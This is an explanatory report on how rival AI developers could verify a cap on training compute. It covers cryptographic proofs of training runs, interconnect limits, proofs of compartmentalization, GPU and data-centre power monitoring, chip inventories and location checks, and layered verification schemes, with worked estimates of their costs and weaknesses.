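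Detecting violations quickly also makes breaking an agreement less attractive. Aarne and Petrie consider two sides that value winning the race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power. They estimate that even if the first to break the agreement had a 75% chance of winning, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in. In a simpler version of the calculation, the existing balance is worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. Without any risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, which is more than the 1 from keeping it. If faster detection reduces the chance of winning to 60%, breaking the agreement is worth only 0.9, so neither side would want to do it even if it thought the race was perfectly safe.

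### What leaks anyway

If B can keep changing the limit, asking for proof that A's total is below it can reveal roughly what the total is. B could ask whether the total was below the middle of the possible range, then ask about the middle of whichever half remained. Ten answers would narrow the range about a thousandfold. The parties should fix the limit in advance and agree how often either can ask.

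Who answers first can matter too. If A proves in the morning that it has paused training, B could decide in the afternoon whether to do the same. To prevent this, both could commit to their records for the same period before either revealed its own, as in the coin flip.

Sensors installed to detect tampering can also leak information. Harack and colleagues warn that readings of a GPU's power use, taken 1,000 times a second, can reveal data even when confidential computing is on. Totals over longer periods are much safer. Precisely timed readings could also give away the location of a secret military data centre, because an adversary could cause a loud noise or an electromagnetic pulse and see when the sensors picked it up.

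B could infer how much traffic A handles from the number of hashes alone. A data centre that produced 200 million tokens a second, with one token in each packet and 100 packets in each hash, would send B 2 million hashes a second. If that number fell by half, B would learn that A's business had slowed or that A had moved its customers elsewhere. A could hide this by sending dummy traffic at quiet times. But a fall in traffic also leaves A with spare chips, and B would want to know how A was using them.

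## Proving limits on training without revealing the run

Suppose developers A and B agree that neither will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any training run. A wants to prove that it has kept to this without showing B its data, code or weights. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token could train on at most

10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

or about 17 trillion. With 500 billion parameters, the limit would be about 33 trillion. B doesn't need to know which combination A chose, as long as it can check that the total stays below the cap.

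*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several laws that already use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and California's SB 53 regulates developers whose models took more than 10²⁶. Neither law forbids large runs. Both depend on what developers report, and Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

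B also has to worry about runs that A doesn't mention. A proof that one declared run used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't show what the rest of A's chips did that month, so B would want evidence that those chips weren't used for other large training runs.

### Snapshots and retraining

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme for both problems. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough records of every run to explain how each snapshot came about. Inspectors would pick snapshots from a sample of chips and retrain short stretches of the declared runs to see whether they got the same weights. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden run.

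*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added ways to check which data a model had trained on. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, so it can't later pick a seed that supports a false account. Another relies on models temporarily doing unusually well on examples they have just seen. If a snapshot of the model shows no such effect on the examples the developer says it had just seen, the developer probably trained on something else. In experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from earlier research on proving that training took place.

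Whoever checks a run by retraining needs the weights and the data, and rounding differences can make an honest run fail the check. *OVIG* (2026) handles rounding by comparing gradients and accepting differences no larger than those that harmless rounding produces in practice. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary GPU does the training, and a protected processor, called a trusted execution environment, recomputes the gradients for a small random subset of steps. It stops the run if its gradients differ from the GPU's by more than a tolerance, and otherwise signs a certificate at the end. B doesn't need to receive the data, but has to trust a processor that A owns and could open.

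Cryptographic proofs avoid both kinds of trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning that can also enforce quotas on data sources. The proofs of individual training steps combine into one proof for each pass through the data, and those combine into one final proof. But fine-tuning uses much less compute than the largest training runs, which are the ones a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP concerns.

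### A proof for a whole training run

Researchers had estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that the added cost could be 2 to 10%. In their protocol, the developer commits to everything during training but proves only the small pieces that the verifier picks at random.

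1. Before training, A publishes a hash that commits it to a description of the model and procedure, the data, the starting weights and the cap.
2. B picks random examples from the committed data. A performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the description, which ties the commitment to work on a real machine.
3. During training, A's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step and add the hashes to a chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
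4. B picks a step, one part of its calculation and some random entries in the result. A reloads the stored weights, repeats the calculation and proves that the entries match the chain. For data that crossed the network, they also have to match the taps' record.

Every proof of a step also carries a running total of the compute:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

If the trillion-parameter model processes 16 million tokens per step, each step adds 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The cap allows 1,041,666 steps, and A can't produce a valid proof for the next step. B sees the cap and the hashes and can work out the number of layers and the approximate size of the model, but the rest of the description stays private.

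### Why the cost might be bearable

Checking a matrix multiplication with a random list of numbers, as in proofs of inference, doesn't work here. The two sides of the comparison add floating-point numbers in different orders, so rounding makes them differ even when the answer is right. FlashProve avoids this by converting the model to integers, but B wants a proof of the training that A's GPUs actually did, rounding included. Peigné and colleagues therefore recompute a random sample of entries exactly as a GPU would. If 1% of the entries in a result were wrong, a sample of 4,605 would miss all the errors with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, by the usual sampling formula. Sampling cuts the work of proving a step roughly 100,000-fold.

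The cost estimate is for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, with an assumed training budget of $100 million. Even with sampling, proving one full step would take 1,024 GPUs about 7 hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would take 80 years and cost $1.4 billion. B would therefore ask for full proofs of perhaps ten steps, 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, and a few hundred checks of intermediate size. Together these would cost about $326,000, or a third of 1% of the training budget.

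Most of the 2 to 10% slowdown comes from making the GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that A can repeat a step exactly. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2%, with larger slowdowns on longer texts. The hashing would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%.

If B cares only about the cap, it needs far fewer checks, because A can't hide a lot of extra compute in a few wrong entries and would have to misstate something large.

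| What A understates | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| The width of the model's layers | The real weights don't fit the structure A committed to, so A fails when B asks to see one |
| The number of layers | The output of the last declared layer doesn't lead to the committed result |
| The amount of data | Some steps use examples that aren't in the committed data |
| The number of steps | The taps count more exchanges between servers than A declared |

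If A trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks catch it with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a developer that doubled its data. It would take 49 checks to have the same chance of catching one that added only 10%, but that developer would also have gained much less. Peigné and colleagues estimate that verifying a compute cap would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a run of this size.

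### What nobody has built yet

Apart from the measured slowdown, these figures are estimates for a system that doesn't exist. Peigné and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the stage of training that works out how each weight should change. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this stage for a full language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

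The taps need work too. The order in which data crosses a cable depends on software settings, so the parties need an agreed way to match the traffic to A's commitments. The taps also can't capture traffic between GPUs in the same server, where fixing the order of addition is much harder. In the team's tests, the available methods for fixing it lost 64 to 89% of the bandwidth. Chips also sometimes make undetected errors. There might be a hundred to a thousand in a run of this size, and B would have to distinguish them from small acts of cheating.

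The design covers only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, so it probably excludes most of A's and B's frontier work. Peigné and colleagues say these can be added without a redesign. They also point out that every fine-tuned model starts from a pre-training run, so a verifier has to be able to check pre-training first.

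### Accounting for the rest of the chips

A valid proof for one run doesn't cover A's other work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show that chips weren't part of a large training run. A can show that the chips were incapable of it, or that they spent enough of their time on something else.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), part of the flexHEG proposal, describes how A could account for its chips' time by proving that no workload contributed to a forbidden run and that the workloads together add up to the full capacity of its data centres. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 8% of that, so A would have to account for more than 92% of the year's capacity to rule out a hidden run above the cap, or more than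 96% of two years' capacity if the run could last that long. Honest developers also have gaps in their accounts, because chips break down or wait for work, and B can't know what happened in a gap without other evidence.

### Slow links between groups of chips

To make the chips incapable of large training, the parties can restrict how fast they communicate. O’Gara and colleagues describe fixed pods, groups of chips with fast connections inside and very slow ones to the outside. Suppose each pod has a link of 1 Gbit/s. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, take up 2 TB, and sending them once takes

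(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds

or about 4.4 hours. A run with 100,000 steps would spend 50 years just sending gradients. At about 4 bytes a token, the same link can carry 31 million tokens of text every second, far more than a rack of 72 GPUs could read or write.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB a second. Image generation peaked at around 700 KB a second, and video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. All three kinds of inference would fit under a limit of 1 MB a second, which eases the worry that such a limit would rule out video generation. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so the parties would need an exception for that.

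They also tested DiLoCo, a training method that needs little communication, and had the servers exchange updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, which set off the alarm. A more careful developer would spread the traffic out. At the alarm's other limit, 2 GB an hour, sending 100 GB would take 50 hours, so training would be slow but would produce no bursts.

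The monitor in this prototype was software on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivially easy to fake. They suggest the prototype as a first step for developers who want to build confidence, and urge others to attack it on larger and more realistic systems.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes two restrictions on top of a 1 Gbit/s limit. Each pod would have only enough memory to run the largest current models, and a router would send requests to pods at random, so that one pod couldn't easily pass work to another. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours. With a 10 Gbit/s limit, the estimate falls to 35 times as many. These figures come from an AI-generated analysis, and the company hasn't built the system.

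The penalty is so large mainly because the new model wouldn't fit in one rack. Training needs several times as much memory per parameter as inference, and a full copy of the data structures needed to train such a model would fill 36 to 71 racks. Methods like DiLoCo usually need a full copy in each group of chips, and the tenfold slowdown calculated earlier for a trillion-parameter model assumed that each rack could hold one. Lucid Computing accepts that its design gives weaker guarantees for models below the current frontier size and for entirely new training methods.

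Better methods would also matter outside the monitored pods. Rahman used a simulator to estimate that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by training on scattered hardware, though less efficiently than in one cluster. The results extrapolate well beyond published experiments, but a bandwidth limit that relies on today's algorithms may stop working as algorithms improve.

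### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, looks for a difference between inference and training that doesn't depend on the algorithm. Suppose A freezes its model weights and software and commits to them. A workload is compartmentalized if its traffic divides into separate input-output pairs, and each output can be reproduced from the frozen files and its own small input with a limited amount of computing. Answering customers naturally has this property, because the answer to one prompt doesn't depend on what the machine did earlier for somebody else.

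Training lacks it because each step builds on all the steps before. To reproduce a late step, a computer must either repeat the run from the beginning or receive the weights and working data as they stood just before that step. Here are rough figures for the trillion-parameter model, with 2 bytes for each token of text and a conventional 16 bytes of training data structures for each parameter:

| Task to reproduce | Input besides the frozen files | Computation |
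|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt of a million tokens | 2 MB | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| One late training step | 16 TB | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| A whole run at the cap | 33 TB | 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even a limit that leaves generous room for the prompt would be millions of times too small for the input to the training step. A could try to shrink that input, but would have to shrink it by a factor of millions.

To check the property, B can use the taps, random samples and sealed room described earlier. A divides the recorded traffic into pairs, and each rerun must stay within agreed limits on data and computing. B needs to see only the fingerprints, the sizes and whether the results match. B doesn't need a list of approved models, so A can keep even the identity of its model secret. The ICML paper argues that no data centre could pass the protocols while doing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed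 to do so.

DiLoCo weakens bandwidth limits, but it doesn't help A here. Each pod's update depends on weights that have changed many times since the freeze, so the sealed computer couldn't reproduce that update from a small input. The argument would weaken if someone found a way to train a strong model from pieces that hardly depend on each other.

A also has to update its products sometimes, and each time it replaces the frozen files, it could substitute a model that it has trained a little further. Monthly replacements would give it only twelve chances a year to do this, whereas training takes thousands of sequential steps. But A could also bring in a finished model from an undeclared site. A small fine-tuning job might also fit within the limits, so passing the test is evidence against frontier training but not against all training.

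### What a compute cap leaves out

Reinforcement learning complicates all these methods. Suppose a model with N parameters makes ten equally long attempts at each problem and then trains on the best one. For each token it trains on, the training takes 6N operations and generating the ten attempts takes another 20N. If the cap covers only the training, 77% of the computation falls outside it. If the cap also covers the attempts, B has to know which of A's inference was for training and which was for customers.

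Like reruns, compartmentalization doesn't settle this, because a frozen model's attempts pass as inference. If a developer tries to keep updating the model on the monitored chips, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests stricter checks, such as wiping the memory every few minutes or accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation. The post's author first doubted that anyone could develop such measures at short notice but later decided it was feasible. Peigné and colleagues would instead extend their proof by having A commit to the random seeds, so that A can reproduce every attempt. They would start with mathematics and programming, where fixed rules can score the answers.

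Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, raises a similar problem. Suppose A's trillion-parameter model generates 2 trillion tokens, and a 100-billion-parameter model trains on them. Generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. The total is about 5% of the cap, though the small model benefits from everything that went into the large one. Ansari names distillation and fine-tuning among the ways around compute thresholds.

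A could also divide a large run into small ones. It might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, declare the run finished, and use the result as the starting weights for a second run of the same size. Each run would have a valid proof, but the final model would have used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. B could address this by requiring A to show that the starting weights it committed to were either random, with a seed committed in advance as in the method of Choi and colleagues, or the result of an earlier run whose total carries over into the new counter. The same rule could add a teacher's compute to that of a distilled model, if A admits where the training text came from. It wouldn't help if the teacher belonged to another company, or if A trained several models separately and then combined their answers. An agreement could instead cap A's total training compute for the year, but that would also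 restrict a developer that wanted many small models and no large one.

Extra inference can partly replace training as well. Rahman notes that a developer can get better results from a smaller model by using more computing power each time it runs. A cap on training alone therefore raises the computing power A needs per run more than it limits what A can do.

### How a fixed cap gets looser

Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms made pre-training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP three years from now would match a run 27 times as large, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, using today's methods.

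An agreement that also slowed research would loosen more gradually. Rahman assumes gains of 50% a year under strict limits, which would multiply the value of the capped run by about 3.4 in three years. That assumption is very uncertain, especially if AI systems do much of the research and the agreement doesn't restrict running them.

The parties could lower the cap to compensate, although reporting thresholds have come under pressure to rise. A fixed threshold covers more models as frontier training runs grow, and Ansari reports that some researchers want the EU to raise its figure to 10²⁶. A rule about which models need a safety evaluation can use a higher threshold as the frontier advances, but a cap meant to keep capability from increasing has to come down.

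Each reduction in the cap makes compliance harder to check. To offset threefold yearly gains, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. A's 100,000 chips could do that much work in little more than a day. A would have to account for 99.7% of its capacity, instead of 92%, to rule out a hidden run of that size over a year.

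## Detecting computation that was never declared

Every method so far starts from something A has declared, such as a training run or a group of chips. A could also break its promise with work it never declares. That work might run on machines B already monitors, mixed in with permitted jobs, or on chips B doesn't know exist. B can look for physical traces of the extra work on the monitored machines, but it has to find the unknown chips before it can check them.

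### Measuring the current into a GPU

A GPU's power draw varies from moment to moment in a pattern that depends on its work. In training, for example, the draw dips briefly each time the GPU updates the weights. A sensor clamped around the supply cable can record this pattern without using the chip's software, so A can't fake the readings by changing a program.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put such a sensor on one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not learned from. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99%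 of the training under three of the disguises but only 48 to 88% under the fourth. A rule aimed at the dip raised that to at least 98%, but a real cheat would try to find a disguise the study didn't test.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model only to permitted work, so that anything else would look unusual and there was no need to anticipate how it might be disguised. The data were 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 GPU, which spent most of that time running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The method has four steps.

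1. Record the GPU while it is idle, reading prompts and writing answers, and fit the model to those recordings.
2. Set a threshold with separate recordings of permitted work, so that 95% of their five-second windows score below it.
3. Monitor the GPU, scoring a new five-second window every second.
4. Raise an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid short bursts of training among permitted inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that counted, the shortest of which lasted about 5 seconds, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

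These are excellent results for a sensor that needs no help from the chip, but they depend on the recordings in the first two steps, which inspectors have to make on A's own machine. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so anyone would have noticed the mistake. Corrupted recordings did more harm. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes that set the threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training, and the monitor raised no extra alarms to reveal the problem.

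B therefore has to make sure that A can't train anything during the recordings. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days, because a model fitted to a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of permitted inference on other days. B should also test the monitor from time to time with work it knows is training. This work has to resemble what A might hide, because the corrupted monitor still detected more than 99% of undisguised training.

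An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. Scientific computing would set it off too, and so would a new product that A forgot to declare. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation before any accusation.

### 270,000 false alarms a day

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable until B monitors 100,000 GPUs separately:

100,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 270,000 false alarms a day

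Even this figure is very uncertain. The GPU ran inference for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle the rest of the time, which is when the single alarm came. Half an hour of inference without an alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, or 15 million a day for the whole fleet. If B's inspectors could investigate ten alarms a day, each GPU would have to average no more than about one false alarm every 27 years.

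B can do much better by looking at many GPUs together. At the measured rate, the fleet would produce about 190 false alarms a minute. If these were unrelated, more than 300 in one minute would be extremely unlikely, while a hidden run on 1,000 GPUs would set off roughly 1,000 alarms at once. But false alarms may well be related. If A updated its software on every machine one night, the current might change everywhere, and B would get 100,000 false alarms.

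B can check the alarms against a second kind of evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) combined nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine types of GPU and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. If B acted only when the two methods agreed, and their mistakes were unrelated, the 270,000 false alarms would fall to about 8,300. Inspectors couldn't visit that many machines, but B could use the remaining alarms to choose which of A's recorded work to recompute.

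Requiring both methods to agree makes evasion easier, because A then has to fool only one of them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 to 87% of the hardest disguised training. The GPU's own readings also pass through software that A controls, so they count as evidence only if the hardware protects them from tampering. B might do better to investigate further when the readings look suspicious, but never to dismiss an alarm because they look normal.

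### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on the data centre's main supply would avoid the need for 100,000 sensors. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built software that can follow this rhythm from only two meter readings a second, even when the rhythm speeds up or slows down.

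With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute observation, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training. A day contains 288 such observations, so B would get about three false alarms a day from each data centre if it judged each one separately. Combining a day's evidence into one decision reduced this to about one false alarm in a thousand days. The best disguise the team found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small test, training with that disguise needed 93% more computation to get the same result.

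The power data were simulated, because companies keep measurements of whole data centres private. Some harmless work, such as a batch of inference jobs that start together, has a similar rhythm. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand to protect the electricity grid could also flatten the signal, so the meter would have to sit between that equipment and the chips.

B might hope to get more from the total on the meter, since every calculation uses energy. The difficulty is that the same calculation can use more or less energy depending on the numbers in it and how the chip is running. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much this leaves unexplained:

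hidden operations ≤ ((r_max − r_min) × D + W) / h

D is the number of declared operations, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy each might need, W is the uncertainty in the energy the machine uses for everything else over the same period, and h is the least energy a hidden operation could use. On an Nvidia A100, a declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a hidden one as little as 0.51. Ignoring W, the uncertainty in each declared operation's energy could be enough to run about two hidden ones ((2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51).

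The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. With both limits, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a simpler number format that the chip processes faster. In an actual test, the team hid work equal to 0.41 times a machine's capacity.

If B reruns the declared work and measures its energy, the bound falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if B also assumes that the hidden work resembles real AI computation and knows more about the machine's idle power. But rerunning helps only if B knows how fast the chip's clock was running, which no verifier can yet establish, though an antenna beside the rack might make it possible.

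If a bound of 0.059 applied to a whole fleet, which the team doesn't claim, A could still hide the work of 5,900 of its 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs, running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 16 months. Measuring total energy is therefore a useful way to check A's accounts, but by itself it is a poor way to enforce a cap.

### Counting the world's chips

None of these sensors helps with a building B has never heard of. To find out whether there is one, B can start at the factories. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could record every new chip and then do the arithmetic:

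missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found

The result is only as accurate as the records. If factories had made 30 million chips and the count of those found was off by 1%, the error would be 300,000 chips, enough for several very large data centres.

Sales records identify a chip's buyer, who may have passed it on. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia products into China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An inventory has to record the rack where each chip runs, and inspectors have to go there and check the serial numbers against it. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspectors have to arrive unannounced or at very short notice, because an owner with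 enough warning could move whatever it wanted to hide.

Power use and satellite images can point inspectors to sites that don't appear in sales records. Large data centres need substations, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, and they take months to build. But an image can't show what is inside a building, and a warehouse with a few thousand chips may look like any other warehouse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

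### Checking location by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A server in a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds means that

distance ≤ 100 × t km

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, and the signal travels through optical fibre, the chip is within 500 km. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Radio travels faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

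The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check can still fail if somebody copies the chip's key and has another computer near the server answer for it. Researchers have stolen signing keys from server processors, as in the TEE.fail attack. If a chip doesn't answer, it may be broken, unplugged or hidden, and the owner should have to show it to an inspector. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, even if the chip passes.

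American law may soon require something of this kind. As drafted, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop chip smuggling to China, would allow inspections, statements by companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in March 2026. In June its sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding chip security to the annual defence bill, starting with a government assessment of which methods would work (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Business Times confirmed that the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act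 and expected Congress to pass it within days. As of 9 December, the defence bill was not yet law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the tracking. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. The company already has software of its own, Fleet Intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). A tool like that could help honest owners keep track of their chips, but it would do little to stop smugglers unless the chips couldn't run without it.

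The act would be of limited use to A and B. The March version covers chips that are exported or already abroad, so two American developers couldn't use it to check each other's data centres at home. It requires only one of the permitted methods, which the Commerce Department would choose and have up to a year to impose. If the department chose periodic inspections, nobody would have to build location checks into the chips.

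### What the untraced chips could train

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, relies on finding nearly all existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, gives its estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of them. Most are in huge data centres that would be hard to hide, and customer records would lead to many of the rest.

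Nobody publishes an exact count of the world's AI chips. If the stock at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 30 million Nvidia H100s, which is a rough guess, the missing 1.5% comes to 450,000. Each H100 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so together they could do

450,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day

| Share of the stock that is hidden | H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
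|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 450,000 | 6 days |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 2.6 years |

By this estimate, tracing 98.5% of chips would be far from enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even Plan A's more optimistic figure of 0.1% of computing power unmonitored would leave enough for four forbidden runs a year.

The calculation assumes that all the hidden chips work together. If each H100 drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a single site holding all of them would need about 630 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. If the chips were spread over 100 sites, each site would need only about 6 megawatts, which is far less conspicuous. But a site working alone would take 21 months to reach the cap. The owner could save time by training across several sites, but this would create more traffic between them, and more people would know about the training.

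Plan A aims instead to prevent a secret project from overtaking everyone else. Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. The same 1.5% could break a training cap in a week, but a project trying to overtake its rivals would need many runs and experiments, while those rivals had over 60 times as much computing power. The decade estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic in the table, since it depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many of those improvements reach the secret project.

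Ordinary computers seem to be a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest training run on scattered machines at about 0.1% the size of a frontier run, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10% of those in the world, and nobody could recruit that many in secret.

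### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification because no single method covers both monitored machines and hidden chips. They divide verification into four parts: checking that declared work happened as described, checking that it followed the rules, accounting for all use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. Each layer would combine several mechanisms to cover all four parts, so a complete layer could verify an agreement by itself.

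| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Most detailed view of what a chip does | Severe security problems, including suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and probably needs separate trusted computers |
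| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and almost ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | A country may be able to do it alone | Hard for others to verify, and more hostile |

Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the first three layers until the technology improves substantially. The other three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but a government could use some of their methods, such as interviews or better lie detectors, against its citizens for other purposes.

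Several mediocre layers can make a good system. If layer i misses a violation with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is

m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × m₄ × m₅ × m₆

With six layers that each miss half of all violations, this is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

The multiplication is wrong if one cause can defeat several layers together. Imagine a 20% chance that A has found a site and a staff so well hidden that every layer fails. In all other cases, let each layer miss the violation 37.5% of the time. Each layer still misses half of all violations overall, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. But the chance of evading all six is now

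0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375⁶ ≈ 20%

which is about 13 times as high. Adding a seventh layer with the same blind spot would hardly change it.

Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", and it's true that a flaw in Nvidia's firmware wouldn't stop a whistleblower and that a loyal workforce wouldn't change a power meter's reading. But some layers share weaknesses. Taps and power meters both require B to know where the data centre is, so neither can monitor an unknown building unless the chip inventory leads B to it. Interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on the same employees. An intelligence agency that relies on informants inside the project may depend on them too, whereas one that intercepts messages or notices unexplained purchases adds a separate source of evidence.

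A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people work on it. If each of 200 employees had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%. AI agents can already do much of the programming and research that a secret project would once have needed people for, so whistleblowers may become less likely just as the hidden chips become more useful. The employees' choices also aren't independent, because a government that picks only loyal staff and threatens their families makes all of them less likely to report.

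## Audited disclosures of how developers use compute

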